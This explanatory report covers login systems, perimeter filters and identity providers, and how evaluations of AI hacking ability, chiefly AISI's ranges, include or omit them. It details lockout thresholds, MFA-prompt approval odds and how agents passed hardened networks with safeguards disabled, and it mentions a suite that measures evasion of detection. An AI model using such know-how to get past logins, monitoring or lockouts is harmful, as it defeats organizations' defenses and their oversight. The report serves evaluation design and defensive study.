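# Realistic Login Systems and Perimeter Defenses in Tests of AI Hacking Ability

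## How do login systems and perimeter defenses work, and how is an AI tested against them?

Organizations that offer services over the internet place several checks between a visitor and the systems behind the website. Some filter traffic as it arrives, and others establish who the visitor is. Security engineers call the filters perimeter defenses because they sit where the organization's network meets the public internet.

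A much newer field measures whether AI models can break into computer networks on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked this ability since 2023. AISI describes this work in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report on a model that the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. Such tests mostly run in simulated networks, and few of those networks have had a realistic login portal, web filter or bot filter at their edge. Following a single request through the checks at an ordinary company helps show what the tests miss without these defenses.

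### The path of a request

Suppose an employee opens her company's web portal from home. Her browser sends a request, a short message identifying the page she wants and containing technical details about the browser and the connection. The request passes through filters before it reaches the company's software. Many companies rent these filters from a provider such as Cloudflare, a US firm that relays traffic for websites.

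One of these filters is a bot defense, a service that tries to tell automated visitors from people by setting a puzzle or scoring the visit in the background. Cloudflare's documentation page *cf.bot_management.score* describes a scale from 1 to 99, where a low score means the request probably came from a bot or an automated agent and a high score means it probably came from a person. Because the score is a likelihood, the company has to choose a cutoff, and a strict one will turn away some real customers. This layer is especially relevant to AI because it can refuse a visitor simply for being automated, so an AI that requests a public page and does nothing harmful may still fail the check.

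A web application firewall (WAF) checks requests before they reach a web application and blocks those that look like attacks. It compares each request with an ordered list of rules. In Cloudflare's version, the rules can cover the IP address (the numerical address of the sender's connection), the path of the page, the headers (technical details sent with the request) and the body, which holds whatever the visitor typed or uploaded. Cloudflare writes some of the rules as signatures of known attacks, and the customer adds others, such as a limit on how many requests one visitor may send in a given time. A separate attack score, from 1 to 99, estimates how likely the request is to be malicious. Depending on the rule, the WAF blocks the request, slows the sender down or requires the sender to pass a challenge first.

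A web application firewall (WAF) is much weaker against an intruder who types a stolen password into the login form, because the request looks like a normal login. Cloudflare reduces this weakness by checking submitted usernames and passwords against those exposed in earlier data breaches, but a password stolen last week from one employee may not be among them.

The order of the filters differs between products. Cloudflare applies the customer's own rules first, then rate limits, then its signatures for known attacks, and then a packaged bot-blocking product, although the customer's rules can already use the bot score. A request that one stage blocks never reaches the next, so it gives testers evidence about the stage that blocked it but not about any later ones.

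After passing the filters, the employee's request reaches the portal, which has no proof yet of who sent it, so the portal sends her browser to a login page. At a small firm, the portal may check the password itself. Larger organizations usually use an identity provider, a system that checks who a user is and confirms the user's identity to other applications. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an identity provider as the system that produces an "assertion", a statement to the application about the login that has just taken place. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe how one provider can serve many separately run applications. Users know this as single sign-on, because one login at the identity provider opens many applications. Anyone who gets through that login can therefore use everything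 connected to it.

The identity provider can refuse a user for a wrong password or a suspended account. It can also require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second proof besides the password, such as a code or a hardware key. NIST recognizes three kinds of proof, which are something the user knows, something the user has, and something the user is, such as a fingerprint. A password followed by a memorized PIN does not count as two factors, because the user knows both. Some devices also require a physical act, such as pressing a button, before they will complete a login. NIST describes this as a countermeasure against malicious software on the user's computer, which might otherwise log in without the user noticing. An AI agent cannot press a physical button, so test designers who include such a device must decide how the simulated employee would respond to the request.

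The application makes the final access decision. It first checks that the assertion comes from a provider it accepts and that the provider issued it for this application. Then it determines what the user may do, usually by applying an automatic rule to attributes such as department or role. For example, a salesperson with a valid login may still be unable to open the payroll pages.

### Defenses that act after entry

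All the layers so far are entry controls, each of which can stop an attack before the attacker reaches anything of value. Other defenses matter only once an attacker is inside. Endpoint protection is software that detects or blocks malicious activity on the computer it runs on, such as a program trying to copy stored passwords. Active defenders are people or AI systems that watch a network and respond to an attack while it happens, for example by disconnecting a machine or locking an account. In a large organization, these people work in a security operations center.

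How much a security team adds varies considerably between organizations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends out red teams, specialists who test an organization's systems by attacking them. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers two such exercises. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the red teams still gained control of the domain (the centrally administered group of machines and accounts) at both organizations. A simulated network described only as having "defenders" could therefore resemble either organization.

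The US National Security Agency recommends both kinds of defense. Its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026), written with AI-aided attackers in mind, lists MFA and patching known flaws among the immediate steps. It treats segmentation (dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest) and continuous monitoring as practices to build toward. One of its principles is "assume breach," which means planning as though an intruder were already inside.

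The two groups overlap somewhat. Most networks have further logins inside them, especially for administrators, and an alert security team may notice an intruder in the identity provider's records while he is still trying to log in. But the distinction matters for testing because entry controls affect whether an attack gets started, while endpoint protection and active defenders affect how far it gets and how long it lasts. An experiment on one group therefore cannot replace an experiment on the other.

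### Testing an AI agent

A language model on its own only produces text. Testers turn it into an AI agent by running it in a loop with tools, such as a command line or browser, so that it can pursue a goal. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from one such agent, which worked with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking tools. In long runs, the software periodically condensed the earlier part of the run's record, because a model can take in only so much text at once.

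Testers give the model a token budget, which caps how much text it can read and write in one attempt. Tokens are fragments of text, often a few letters long. For the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on easier exercises, 50 million on harder ones and 100 million in its simulated networks. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more, so a model that fails at the cap might have succeeded with a larger budget. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network so far, used 73.1 million tokens and cost only $168.

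The same model can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next purely by chance, so AISI usually gives a model five or ten attempts and reports an average. Testers may also switch off the safeguards that lead a public model to refuse such work. AISI did this for Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the results show what the models can do, which may be more than the public versions will do for a customer.

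The simplest exercise is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string of characters, the flag. Competitions for human hackers use the same format. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own methods, said the format appeals to testers because a computer can grade the answer by checking whether the string matches. But the grade is all or nothing, so an agent that fails at the last step scores the same as one that never started, unless the testers add checkpoints or read the record of the run. Ghanem also found the settings too simple. Many tasks involve only Linux and a handful of small simulated machines that can all reach one another, and hardly any include realistic monitoring. Models have meanwhile become good at these tasks. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April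 2025, but a year later AISI measured a 73% success rate on them for Mythos Preview.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where people or AI systems can practice attacks and testers can measure how well they do. The agent has to explore, cope with dead ends and carry what it learns on one machine to another. In the ranges that Ghanem described, firewalls separate groups of machines, the machines run several operating systems, and the goal can be to find a hidden string or to affect the network, such as by getting data out of it. Testers can count how many steps of an attack the agent completed. The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company, has 32 steps.

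### The inside start

An agent's starting point in a range determines which defenses it will meet. In an inside start, the agent already has access to the internal network, so it does not have to break in. AISI describes its ranges as chains of attack steps "that begin at the point of initial network access." When a listener asked Ghanem about attacks that trick users into giving up their passwords, he answered that the ranges assumed the attacker had just gained access. He said there were many ways to get it, and his team wanted to know whether the model could then find its way around the network and expand its limited access.

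Starting the agent inside the network is a reasonable way to divide up a hard problem. It matches the NSA's advice to assume a breach, and testers don't have to choose one way in among many. But it removes every entry control from the experiment. The agent sends no requests from the public internet, so no bot defense scores them and no WAF at the perimeter inspects them. It also doesn't have to log in through an identity provider before it starts. There may be logins further in (Zero Energy's protections include single sign-on), but those guard one part of the network from another.

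A cyber range doesn't have to work this way. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page introduction for educators and trainers, notes that a range can also reproduce the internet side, with web pages, browsers and email. Calls for more realistic tests have tended to focus on the later stages of an attack. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organization RAND, recommends environments with active defenders. AISI's April 2026 plans named active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Leaving these out is a serious gap, and AISI has since added endpoint protection to Zero Energy. But a range could include all of them and still not test an AI against login systems and perimeter defenses.

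Suppose testers build a faithful copy of the internal network of the company with the web portal, and place an agent on a machine inside it. Within a day, the agent finds a weak account, gains administrator rights and copies the research database. The testers correctly record a complete takeover, because the agent has shown that it can do serious damage once it is inside. But the test provides no evidence about whether the agent could have logged in at the portal. The agent would have earned the same score whether the portal required a hardware key or no password at all.

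## Which defenses have the main AI cyber tests included so far?

AISI published results from two simulated company networks in 2026. The Last Ones, reported in April, had very few defenses. Zero Energy, reported in December, had many, but most of them protect the inside of a network, and a setup error let the AI agents skip the stage where they would have had to break in. AISI has therefore not yet measured how well an agent attacking from outside performs against a realistic login portal or web filter. AI laboratories also use outside evaluators such as Irregular, whose tests include a set called Evasion.

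### The Last Ones

AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The range has a planted route, a chain of weaknesses that the designers deliberately left in the network to connect the starting point to the goal.

The security company SpecterOps designed and built the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. According to a company sales page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, its scenarios reproduce attacks that its staff have carried out in clients' networks, and each scenario has a known path to completion.

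A planted route makes a test much easier to score. The designers know that a solution exists, so a failed run is evidence about the agent. They can also divide the route into steps and give partial credit. But a planted route is a hole in the network's defenses. Even if the designers install a strong control, the route may let an agent bypass it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the increase from three successes to six. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10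 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office network, so its failure there was not evidence about the industrial equipment.

AISI reported that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that it did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off security alerts. An agent that tried hundreds of things at random until one worked would therefore score the same as one that made a few careful moves, although a company that monitors its network would be far more likely to notice the first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had gained access to them, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

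AISI also expected ranges without defenses to stop being useful for comparing the strongest models. Once two models both reach a test's maximum score, the test can't show which is better or how fast the field is moving. Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10 still left room for improvement in April, so this was a forecast about later models.

### What Zero Energy added

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. AISI planted no attack route this time, so an agent had to find weaknesses the designers did not know about or had not meant to leave.

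Zorz lists the main protections, drawing on AISI's technical report:

- **Three Active Directory forests.** Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers. A forest is a self-contained installation of it with its own administrators. Zero Energy had one forest for the corporate network, one for management and one for research, so control over one did not automatically bring control over the others.
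- **Single sign-on.**
- **A dedicated administration workstation.** Administrators use a separate machine for their most powerful accounts. Malicious software that reaches the computer where they read email then cannot capture those logins.
- **Signed or encrypted internal traffic.** A signature lets the receiving machine detect a forged or altered message, and encryption hides the contents from anyone listening in.
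- **Endpoint protection.**

These defenses are far more serious than those in The Last Ones, but four of the five limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Companies also use the fifth, single sign-on, to control logins from outside the network, and its strength depends heavily on whether the login requires MFA. Zorz's list does not mention MFA, but the list is explicitly incomplete, so Zero Energy may still have had it. Even then, MFA on the single sign-on page might not have protected the Windows machines behind it, since Windows machines can often log in to one another without a person providing a second proof of identity.

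The agents started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but had no username or password for the network. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest. To prove this, they had to recover the main administrator account's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this objective.

### How the models did

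OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed in every run.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. News coverage often led with GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some articles compared that time with the five months it took to build the test. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares building a test with passing it. AISI did not report how long human attackers would need.

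Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this range reliably. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

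GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. A range with no planted route may have no solution, so if AISI had tested only this model, it could not have known whether the network was too hard for the model or had no way through. The Astra models' successes showed that a route existed. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Without a planted route, there is also no ready-made list of steps to count, so readers cannot tell from "none solved" how close the model came.

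### How the router error changed the test

AISI had intended the agents to start outside the company's protected network and take over some of its externally reachable machines first. But the range's router was misconfigured, so, as Zorz reports, the agents could reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first compromising the external ones. Those services included the domain controllers, the servers that check logins and hold account records.

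The agents still had no credentials, so they had to find a way to gain control of accounts. But in Zero Energy they had in effect started inside the network by accident, so AISI treats the result as one that began from assumed compromise, where the attacker already has a foothold. The 12 successful runs are evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do once it can reach a hardened internal network, but they don't show whether it could have broken in.

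Testers can look for such errors with a control check, a test run before the experiment to confirm that a defense works and that no setup mistake lets an attacker bypass it. Zero Energy shows why this is difficult even for a well-resourced team. AISI had expert builders and a government review of the design, but even when a design is sound, some devices may not follow it.

The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This should let AISI distinguish the ability to break in from the ability to move around afterward. The range will test perimeter defenses only if AISI puts some, such as a WAF, bot defense or MFA, in front of the external machines. Otherwise, the outside start would measure the ability to break into a company that lacks those protections.

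### What else Zero Energy left out

Zero Energy's endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. An agent whose action was blocked could try something else without anyone investigating the first attempt. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an attentive security team many chances to intervene, though a team like the one in CISA's exercises that did not detect the initial intrusion might not notice the attack in that time. Because the range had no active defenders, the results don't show whether the models can avoid detection or keep their access once defenders respond.

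The network also had no cloud identity provider. All its systems ran on the company's own simulated premises, which AISI's technical report, as quoted by Zorz, calls "unusual today." Many organizations have employees log in through a service that an outside company runs on its own servers. Such a service can check the user's location and device as well as the password, and an intruder who controls the internal network does not automatically control the service. But attackers can reach a cloud login from anywhere on the internet, which gives them another target. Zero Energy's single sign-on can't reproduce either effect.

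Zero Energy had no real users, which could have made the test easier or harder. The agent could not exploit employees who reuse passwords, open malicious attachments or approve login requests they should refuse, but there were also no employees to notice and report strange messages. The network was also small and lacked the forgotten machines and outdated software that build up in a real company. Thesis9 notes that a smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

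In Zero Energy, AISI turned off an important Windows protection called Credential Guard. It uses virtualization, which lets one computer run several simulated ones, to keep certain login secrets where the rest of the operating system cannot read them. The computers in Zero Energy were already simulated, so Credential Guard would have needed one layer of virtualization inside another, called nested virtualization, which did not work well. Turning it off could matter because intruders often move through a network by collecting login secrets from one machine after another. But Credential Guard does not protect every place where Windows stores such secrets, and there is no way to tell from AISI's results how many runs it would have stopped.

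The machines also lacked at least two months of security updates. Their most recent updates came from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Some real companies take longer than two months to install updates, while others install urgent ones within days.

The models probably also did worse because they had no human help and no internet access to look things up or download tools. AISI thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling." That is reasonable for the task AISI set, but adding active defenders or Credential Guard would change the task, and a model that passed Zero Energy might then pass less often.

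Comparing AISI's two ranges also doesn't show what the added defenses accomplished. The success rate rose from 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones to 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, even though Zero Energy was better defended. But the models were different, and AISI changed many controls at once and removed the planted route. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder but cannot quantify the difference. To measure the effect of a particular control, AISI would have to run the same model on the same range with and without it.

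### Irregular's suites and the laboratories' ratings

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of tasks, and the two models scored much closer together than they did on Zero Energy. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the Network Attack Simulation suite, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. This illustrates AISI's point about maximum scores, since GPT-6 Astra could not have scored higher and the six-point gap may greatly understate the difference between the models.

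On Irregular's Evasion suite, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Both scores are well below the maximum, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the similarity. If the suite measures the ability to avoid detection or blocking, as its name suggests, GPT-6 Astra may have become much better at finding weaknesses without becoming better at staying hidden. This would fit with its success on Zero Energy, which was not monitored. But the averages do not show which tasks each model passed. The two models might have passed different tasks, or half of the tasks might be easy for both and the other half too hard for either. The scores also do not identify the defenses involved, so they are not evidence that either model can evade a particular company's endpoint protection or bot defense.

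Other results from Irregular, from a suite called FrontierCyber, show a wider gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found and exploited several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. Astra's successful runs were also substantially cheaper, assuming the same price per token. But Irregular recorded no success against fully hardened targets.

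"Hardened" has no fixed meaning in these tests, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's. Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as hardened, had strong internal controls, but it also had older updates, Credential Guard switched off and a router that exposed internal services. A model that solved Zero Energy every time could still fail against a target without those gaps.

The word "hardened" also appears in the rules that OpenAI uses to rate its models. A model reaches "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The definition does not list the controls that make a target hardened.

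OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High," one level below "Critical." Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for that model. In November, it published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for the GPT-6.2 models. Thesis9 reports that the card places both models at Critical, and that AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support that rating, particularly the results under the second condition.

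The results support the claim that the Astra models can plan and carry out a new attack on a network with serious internal defenses. But a company cannot infer from the rating how well its own login page or web application firewall (WAF) would resist an attack, because Zero Energy did not measure entry from outside. Some smaller research tests have examined WAFs directly, including PACEbench, which places them in front of some of its targets.

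### The tests by control

In the table below, "present" means that the testers ran the control somewhere in the test, whether or not the agent had to get past it. "Not stated" means that the results and descriptions discussed above don't establish whether the control was present. The table lists the two perimeter filters as "absent" for The Last Ones because its agents started with access to the internal network.

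| Control | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | Irregular's Evasion suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot defense at the perimeter | Absent | Not stated | Not stated |
| WAF at the perimeter | Absent | Not stated | Not stated |
| MFA | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Single sign-on | Not stated | Present | Not stated |
| Cloud identity provider | Not stated | Absent | Not stated |
| Separate Active Directory forests | Not stated | Present | Not stated |
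| Dedicated administration workstation | Not stated | Present | Not stated |
| Signed or encrypted internal traffic | Not stated | Present | Not stated |
| Credential Guard | Not stated | Absent | Not stated |
| Endpoint protection | Absent | Present | Not stated |
| Active defenders | Absent | Absent | Not stated |

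## How can a test network include a realistic login system?

Testers can add a login system to a cyber range by running an identity provider on their own machines, opening a separate account with a cloud service, or writing a page that only imitates a login. Zero Energy had single sign-on but no cloud identity provider or real users. Testers can work out what a more realistic test has to supply by going through the steps of an ordinary login.

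### A single sign-on login, step by step

The employee who opens her company's portal from home might log in through OpenID Connect, a common standard for single sign-on. Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, supports this standard. The software company Red Hat distributes a version of Keycloak, and a chapter of the manual for that version, *Mitigating security threats*, covers the safeguards at several steps of the login.

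1. The portal finds no record of a current login, so it redirects her browser to the identity provider. The browser carries a return address and a random value, which the portal will use to confirm that the reply belongs to this login. The identity provider will only send her back to an address that matches one the company has registered.
2. She types her username and password. The identity provider checks them and can count failed attempts.
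3. The identity provider applies the company's login policies. These may require a second factor, such as a code from an app on her phone.
4. The identity provider sends her browser back to the portal with a code that works only once. The portal trades the code for a token, a signed statement of who she is, and checks the signature. Red Hat recommends that the code expire in less than ten seconds.
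5. The portal starts a session by storing a cookie, a small piece of data, in her browser. The browser presents the cookie with each later request, so she doesn't have to log in again for every page. The identity provider keeps its own session too, and single sign-on to other applications relies on it.

An attacker who steals a valid token or session cookie may not need the password. A test that consists only of a password box therefore leaves out some of what a real attacker would look for.

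### What the testers have to supply

The test network needs accounts for invented employees, with roles, mailboxes and login histories. It also needs policies that set who must use a second factor and how many failed login attempts the system allows.

A test network also needs a working way to reset passwords, because anyone who can complete a reset has another way in, and a network without one is easier to defend than a real company's. A network that uses Keycloak's reset emails needs a mail server. According to Microsoft, a locked-out user of Entra ID, its cloud identity provider, can log in again immediately after resetting a forgotten password.

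Testers also need logs to find out at which step each attempt stopped. By default, Keycloak does not store login events and writes only errors to its log, according to its *Configuring auditing to track events*. Red Hat's document of the same title lists the events available once an administrator turns auditing on, including lockouts, password resets and the exchange of a code for a token.

Simulated employees need a way to complete the second factor when they log in. If it is a code that changes every 30 seconds, a script can store the secret used to generate the codes and produce a new one at each login. If it is a prompt on a phone, a person or a script must decide whether to approve it. A script that approves every prompt leaves the second factor with almost no protective value. If nobody answers the prompts, the second factor is stronger than at a real company, where some employees approve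 requests they did not start.

The simulated users therefore have to make mistakes at a rate the testers choose. Suppose the users approve one unexpected prompt in 20. An agent that triggers a single prompt would get through 5% of the time, while an agent that triggers ten would get through about 40% if each answer were independent of the others. Real answers are not independent, because an employee who receives several strange prompts in a row may become suspicious and call the help desk. Entra ID can raise an account's risk level when a user denies a prompt and reports it, so simulated users should be able to deny and report prompts too. The result depends heavily on these choices, so testers should publish the rate and ideally run the test at more than one rate.

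### Running an identity provider inside the range

Keycloak produces real redirects, codes, tokens and sessions. Testers can change every setting and read every log, and the test network can stay disconnected from the internet.

However, a fresh installation is weaker than a careful company's. Lockout, which disables an account after too many failed logins, is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, the default threshold is 30 failures. A temporary lockout lasts one minute at first and grows to at most 15 minutes. A separate rule locks an account for a minute if two failures come less than a second apart. This rule is especially relevant to AI agents because they can write scripts that submit passwords much faster than a person can type.

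Administrators can also choose how quickly the lockout grows. Red Hat gives an example with a threshold of five failures and an increment of 30 seconds. Under the default method, the account locks for 30 seconds at the fifth failure and for 60 seconds at the tenth. Under the linear method, the lockout reaches 150 seconds by the ninth failure. Two tests described as "Keycloak with lockout" could therefore differ greatly in how many guesses they allow.

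Other defaults can create openings that a company would normally close. Keycloak accepts unencrypted connections from private network addresses, the kind that ranges use. It also offers its administration console on the same port (numbered connection point) as ordinary logins, and Red Hat advises against exposing the console to outsiders without need. If an agent gets in this way, the result reflects the testers' own installation rather than login systems in general.

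Testers with a Windows range can instead add Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that lets employees log in to web applications with their existing Active Directory accounts. Its 2016 and 2019 versions offer a lockout similar to the one in Entra ID. But Microsoft recommends that customers move these logins to its cloud, so a range built this way reproduces an older setup.

A self-hosted system mainly lacks data on users' normal behavior and on attacks elsewhere. The protections Red Hat describes count failed logins but do not compare a login with the user's habits. Microsoft, by contrast, looks for password guessing across all its customers.

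### Using a dedicated cloud tenant

A tenant is one organization's separate area in a cloud service, with its own accounts and settings. Testers can open a tenant just for the experiment, so the agent faces the same login service as someone attacking a real customer. Zorz reports that most organizations rely on such services, which makes this setup the closest to what an attacker would usually meet. The figures below apply only to Microsoft's service, since Okta's competing service has its own rules.

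Entra ID's lockout is always on. It locks an account after 10 failed attempts, or after 3 for US government customers. The first lockout lasts a minute and later ones last longer, but Microsoft keeps the rate of increase secret because disclosing it would help attackers. Testers therefore cannot copy this rule, which is a good reason to use the real service. Entra ID also keeps separate counts for familiar and unfamiliar locations, so an employee can often still log in from her usual place while an attacker elsewhere is locked out.

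Entra ID tracks the last three wrong passwords and does not count repeats of them toward a lockout. A tester who runs a control check by typing the same wrong password ten times will not trigger the lockout and may conclude that it is broken.

Entra ID may also reject a correct password if it classifies the login as malicious, based on signals such as traffic from the sender's IP address. An agent could therefore fail because of the address the testers gave it.

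Testers can connect the tenant to an Active Directory network inside the range, so that employees use one password for both. Security engineers call this arrangement hybrid identity. Failed guesses at the cloud login can also count against the internal account. Microsoft therefore advises setting the internal lockout threshold at least two or three times higher than the cloud threshold, such as 20 failures against 10, so that the cloud lockout acts first. With the wrong values, an agent guessing passwords from outside could lock employees out of their office computers, and the test would include a disruption that a well-run company would have avoided.

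The drawback of a cloud tenant is that testers have less control. The range needs an internet connection, some protections depend on the license, and Microsoft can change the service between tests.

### Why risk-based login is the hardest part to copy

In a risk-based login, the identity provider estimates how likely it is that the person logging in is not the account's owner. If the risk is high, the company's policy can require more proof or refuse the login. Microsoft uses machine learning to sort this risk into low, medium and high. Much of the estimate comes from comparing details of the login, such as its location, device, browser and network address, with those of the user's earlier logins.

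A new tenant has no login history, which two of Microsoft's risk checks need. The check for unfamiliar logins is off while Microsoft learns a new user's habits, which takes at least five days. Microsoft asks customers who want to trigger this check on purpose to use an account with at least 30 days of history. The check for atypical travel, which looks for logins from places too far apart, needs 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. If testers create a tenant on Monday and run an agent on Tuesday, the settings page may show risk-based login as active even though neither check works yet for any employee.

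Testers can build a history by having scripts log in as the simulated employees for a month. They would have to keep the scripts running between experiments, because an account that goes unused for a long time can return to the learning period. The travel check ignores locations that other people in the organization regularly use, so if the simulated employees and the agent all connect through the same data center, the agent's logins may look like a colleague's. But if every employee logs in at nine o'clock from a single address, the agent may stand out more than it would among real people, who travel and buy new phones. Microsoft's scoring is not public, so testers cannot calculate either effect and can only log in from a new device and location to see whether the service reacts.

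A test network cannot reproduce some signals even with a long history. Microsoft checks for leaked passwords by comparing accounts with real collections of stolen credentials, which will not normally include invented employees. Another check uses data from Microsoft's authenticator app to compare the location of the device that requests a login with the location of the phone that approves it. This check cannot work if a script generates the codes, because there is no phone to locate. In *Generating Additional riskEventType Events in Microsoft EntraID*, a 2025 forum post, the user nikunjbhatt_cds reported deliberately triggering four kinds of detection, one of which concerned applications rather than people. According to the post, Microsoft's documentation said that the remaining kinds could not be simulated securely.

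Many of the checks also come too late to stop the login. Microsoft lists 19 detections for risky logins and calculates 11 of them only after the login. A deliberately triggered travel alert takes two to four hours to appear. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy lasted over five hours, so such an alert could arrive during an attack. It would affect the attack only if an active defender or an automatic policy responded to it.

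### Imitating the login page

A mock is an imitation login page that runs on a small program the testers wrote. The program might compare the password with a stored value and then ask for a code. A mock is quick to build, behaves the same way every time and sends nothing to an outside company. It is good enough for testing whether an agent can recognize a login page, fill in the form and continue.

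But the testers have to write everything behind the page themselves. They can add a lockout or a made-up risk score, but the agent then faces their idea of a login system rather than a real one. A homemade program may also contain flaws that a widely used product does not, so an agent may get past the mock just by finding a programming mistake. It may also fail because it looked for features that every real system has but the mock lacks.

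| Part of the login | Self-hosted Keycloak | Dedicated Entra ID tenant | Mock page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol (redirects, codes, signed tokens) | Real | Real | Absent unless the testers write it |
| Login policies | Real, in Keycloak's form | Real, within the license | Imitated |
| Lockout | Real, but off by default | Real and always on | Imitated or absent |
| Risk scoring from past logins | Not among the protections described above | Real, once accounts have a history | Invented or absent |

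### The same portal in all three builds

Suppose testers give an agent the address of a staff portal and a list of 12 different old passwords for one employee. Only the last still works. The account also requires a code from a phone, which the agent does not have. The agent writes a script that submits all 12 passwords within a second.

With Keycloak's default settings, the agent's first 11 passwords fail and the twelfth works. Keycloak then prompts for the second-factor code, and the agent can go no further. This shows that the second factor stopped an agent that had the right password, but not whether another company's lockout would have stopped it earlier.

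If the testers have turned on Keycloak's lockout, the account locks after the second failure because the attempts came so close together. Keycloak then rejects even the correct password with the same "Invalid username or password" message, to hide the lockout from attackers. Anyone reading only the agent's record would think that all 12 passwords were wrong. The event log would show the lockout, so the testers would know that the login never reached the second factor.

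Entra ID locks the account after about ten failures and displays a message that it is temporarily locked. The agent learns more from this than it did from Keycloak, so it may respond differently. The tenant's risk report could well be empty despite the guessing, because Microsoft's detection for password spraying, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts, appears only after a guess succeeds. An empty report is therefore not evidence that the agent made no attempts. The failed guesses also don't show how Entra ID would have scored the risk of a sign-in with the correct password from an unfamiliar device.

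The mock checks each password in turn, accepts the twelfth and prompts for a code. The outcome looks the same as in Keycloak's default setup, but it is weaker evidence because the agent failed to supply a code required by the testers' own program, not by a real identity provider.

### Existing identity labs

Testers can build on practice networks that security companies and volunteers have published, which focus on accounts and permissions. One of these, Game of Active Directory (GOAD) from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, has five machines in several domains and many common Active Directory weaknesses. Researchers have tested AI agents on it several times. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, describe how to reproduce their tests of language models on GOAD, in which the agents started inside the network. They report that installing and configuring GOAD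 takes up most of the setup time. *PentestJudge* (2025) used a private copy of GOAD to study how agents behave during an attack, and *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) used it to test a system that combines several models.

GOAD represents an internal Windows network, and adding a cloud service to it doesn't necessarily add a cloud login. In *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, Palmer and Chen connect an automated version of GOAD to the cloud service of Elastic, a security monitoring company. The cloud service collects alerts, and the endpoint protection is set to detect attacks without blocking them. Their example attack begins with stolen passwords, but it tries them against the Windows domain rather than a web portal with single sign-on.

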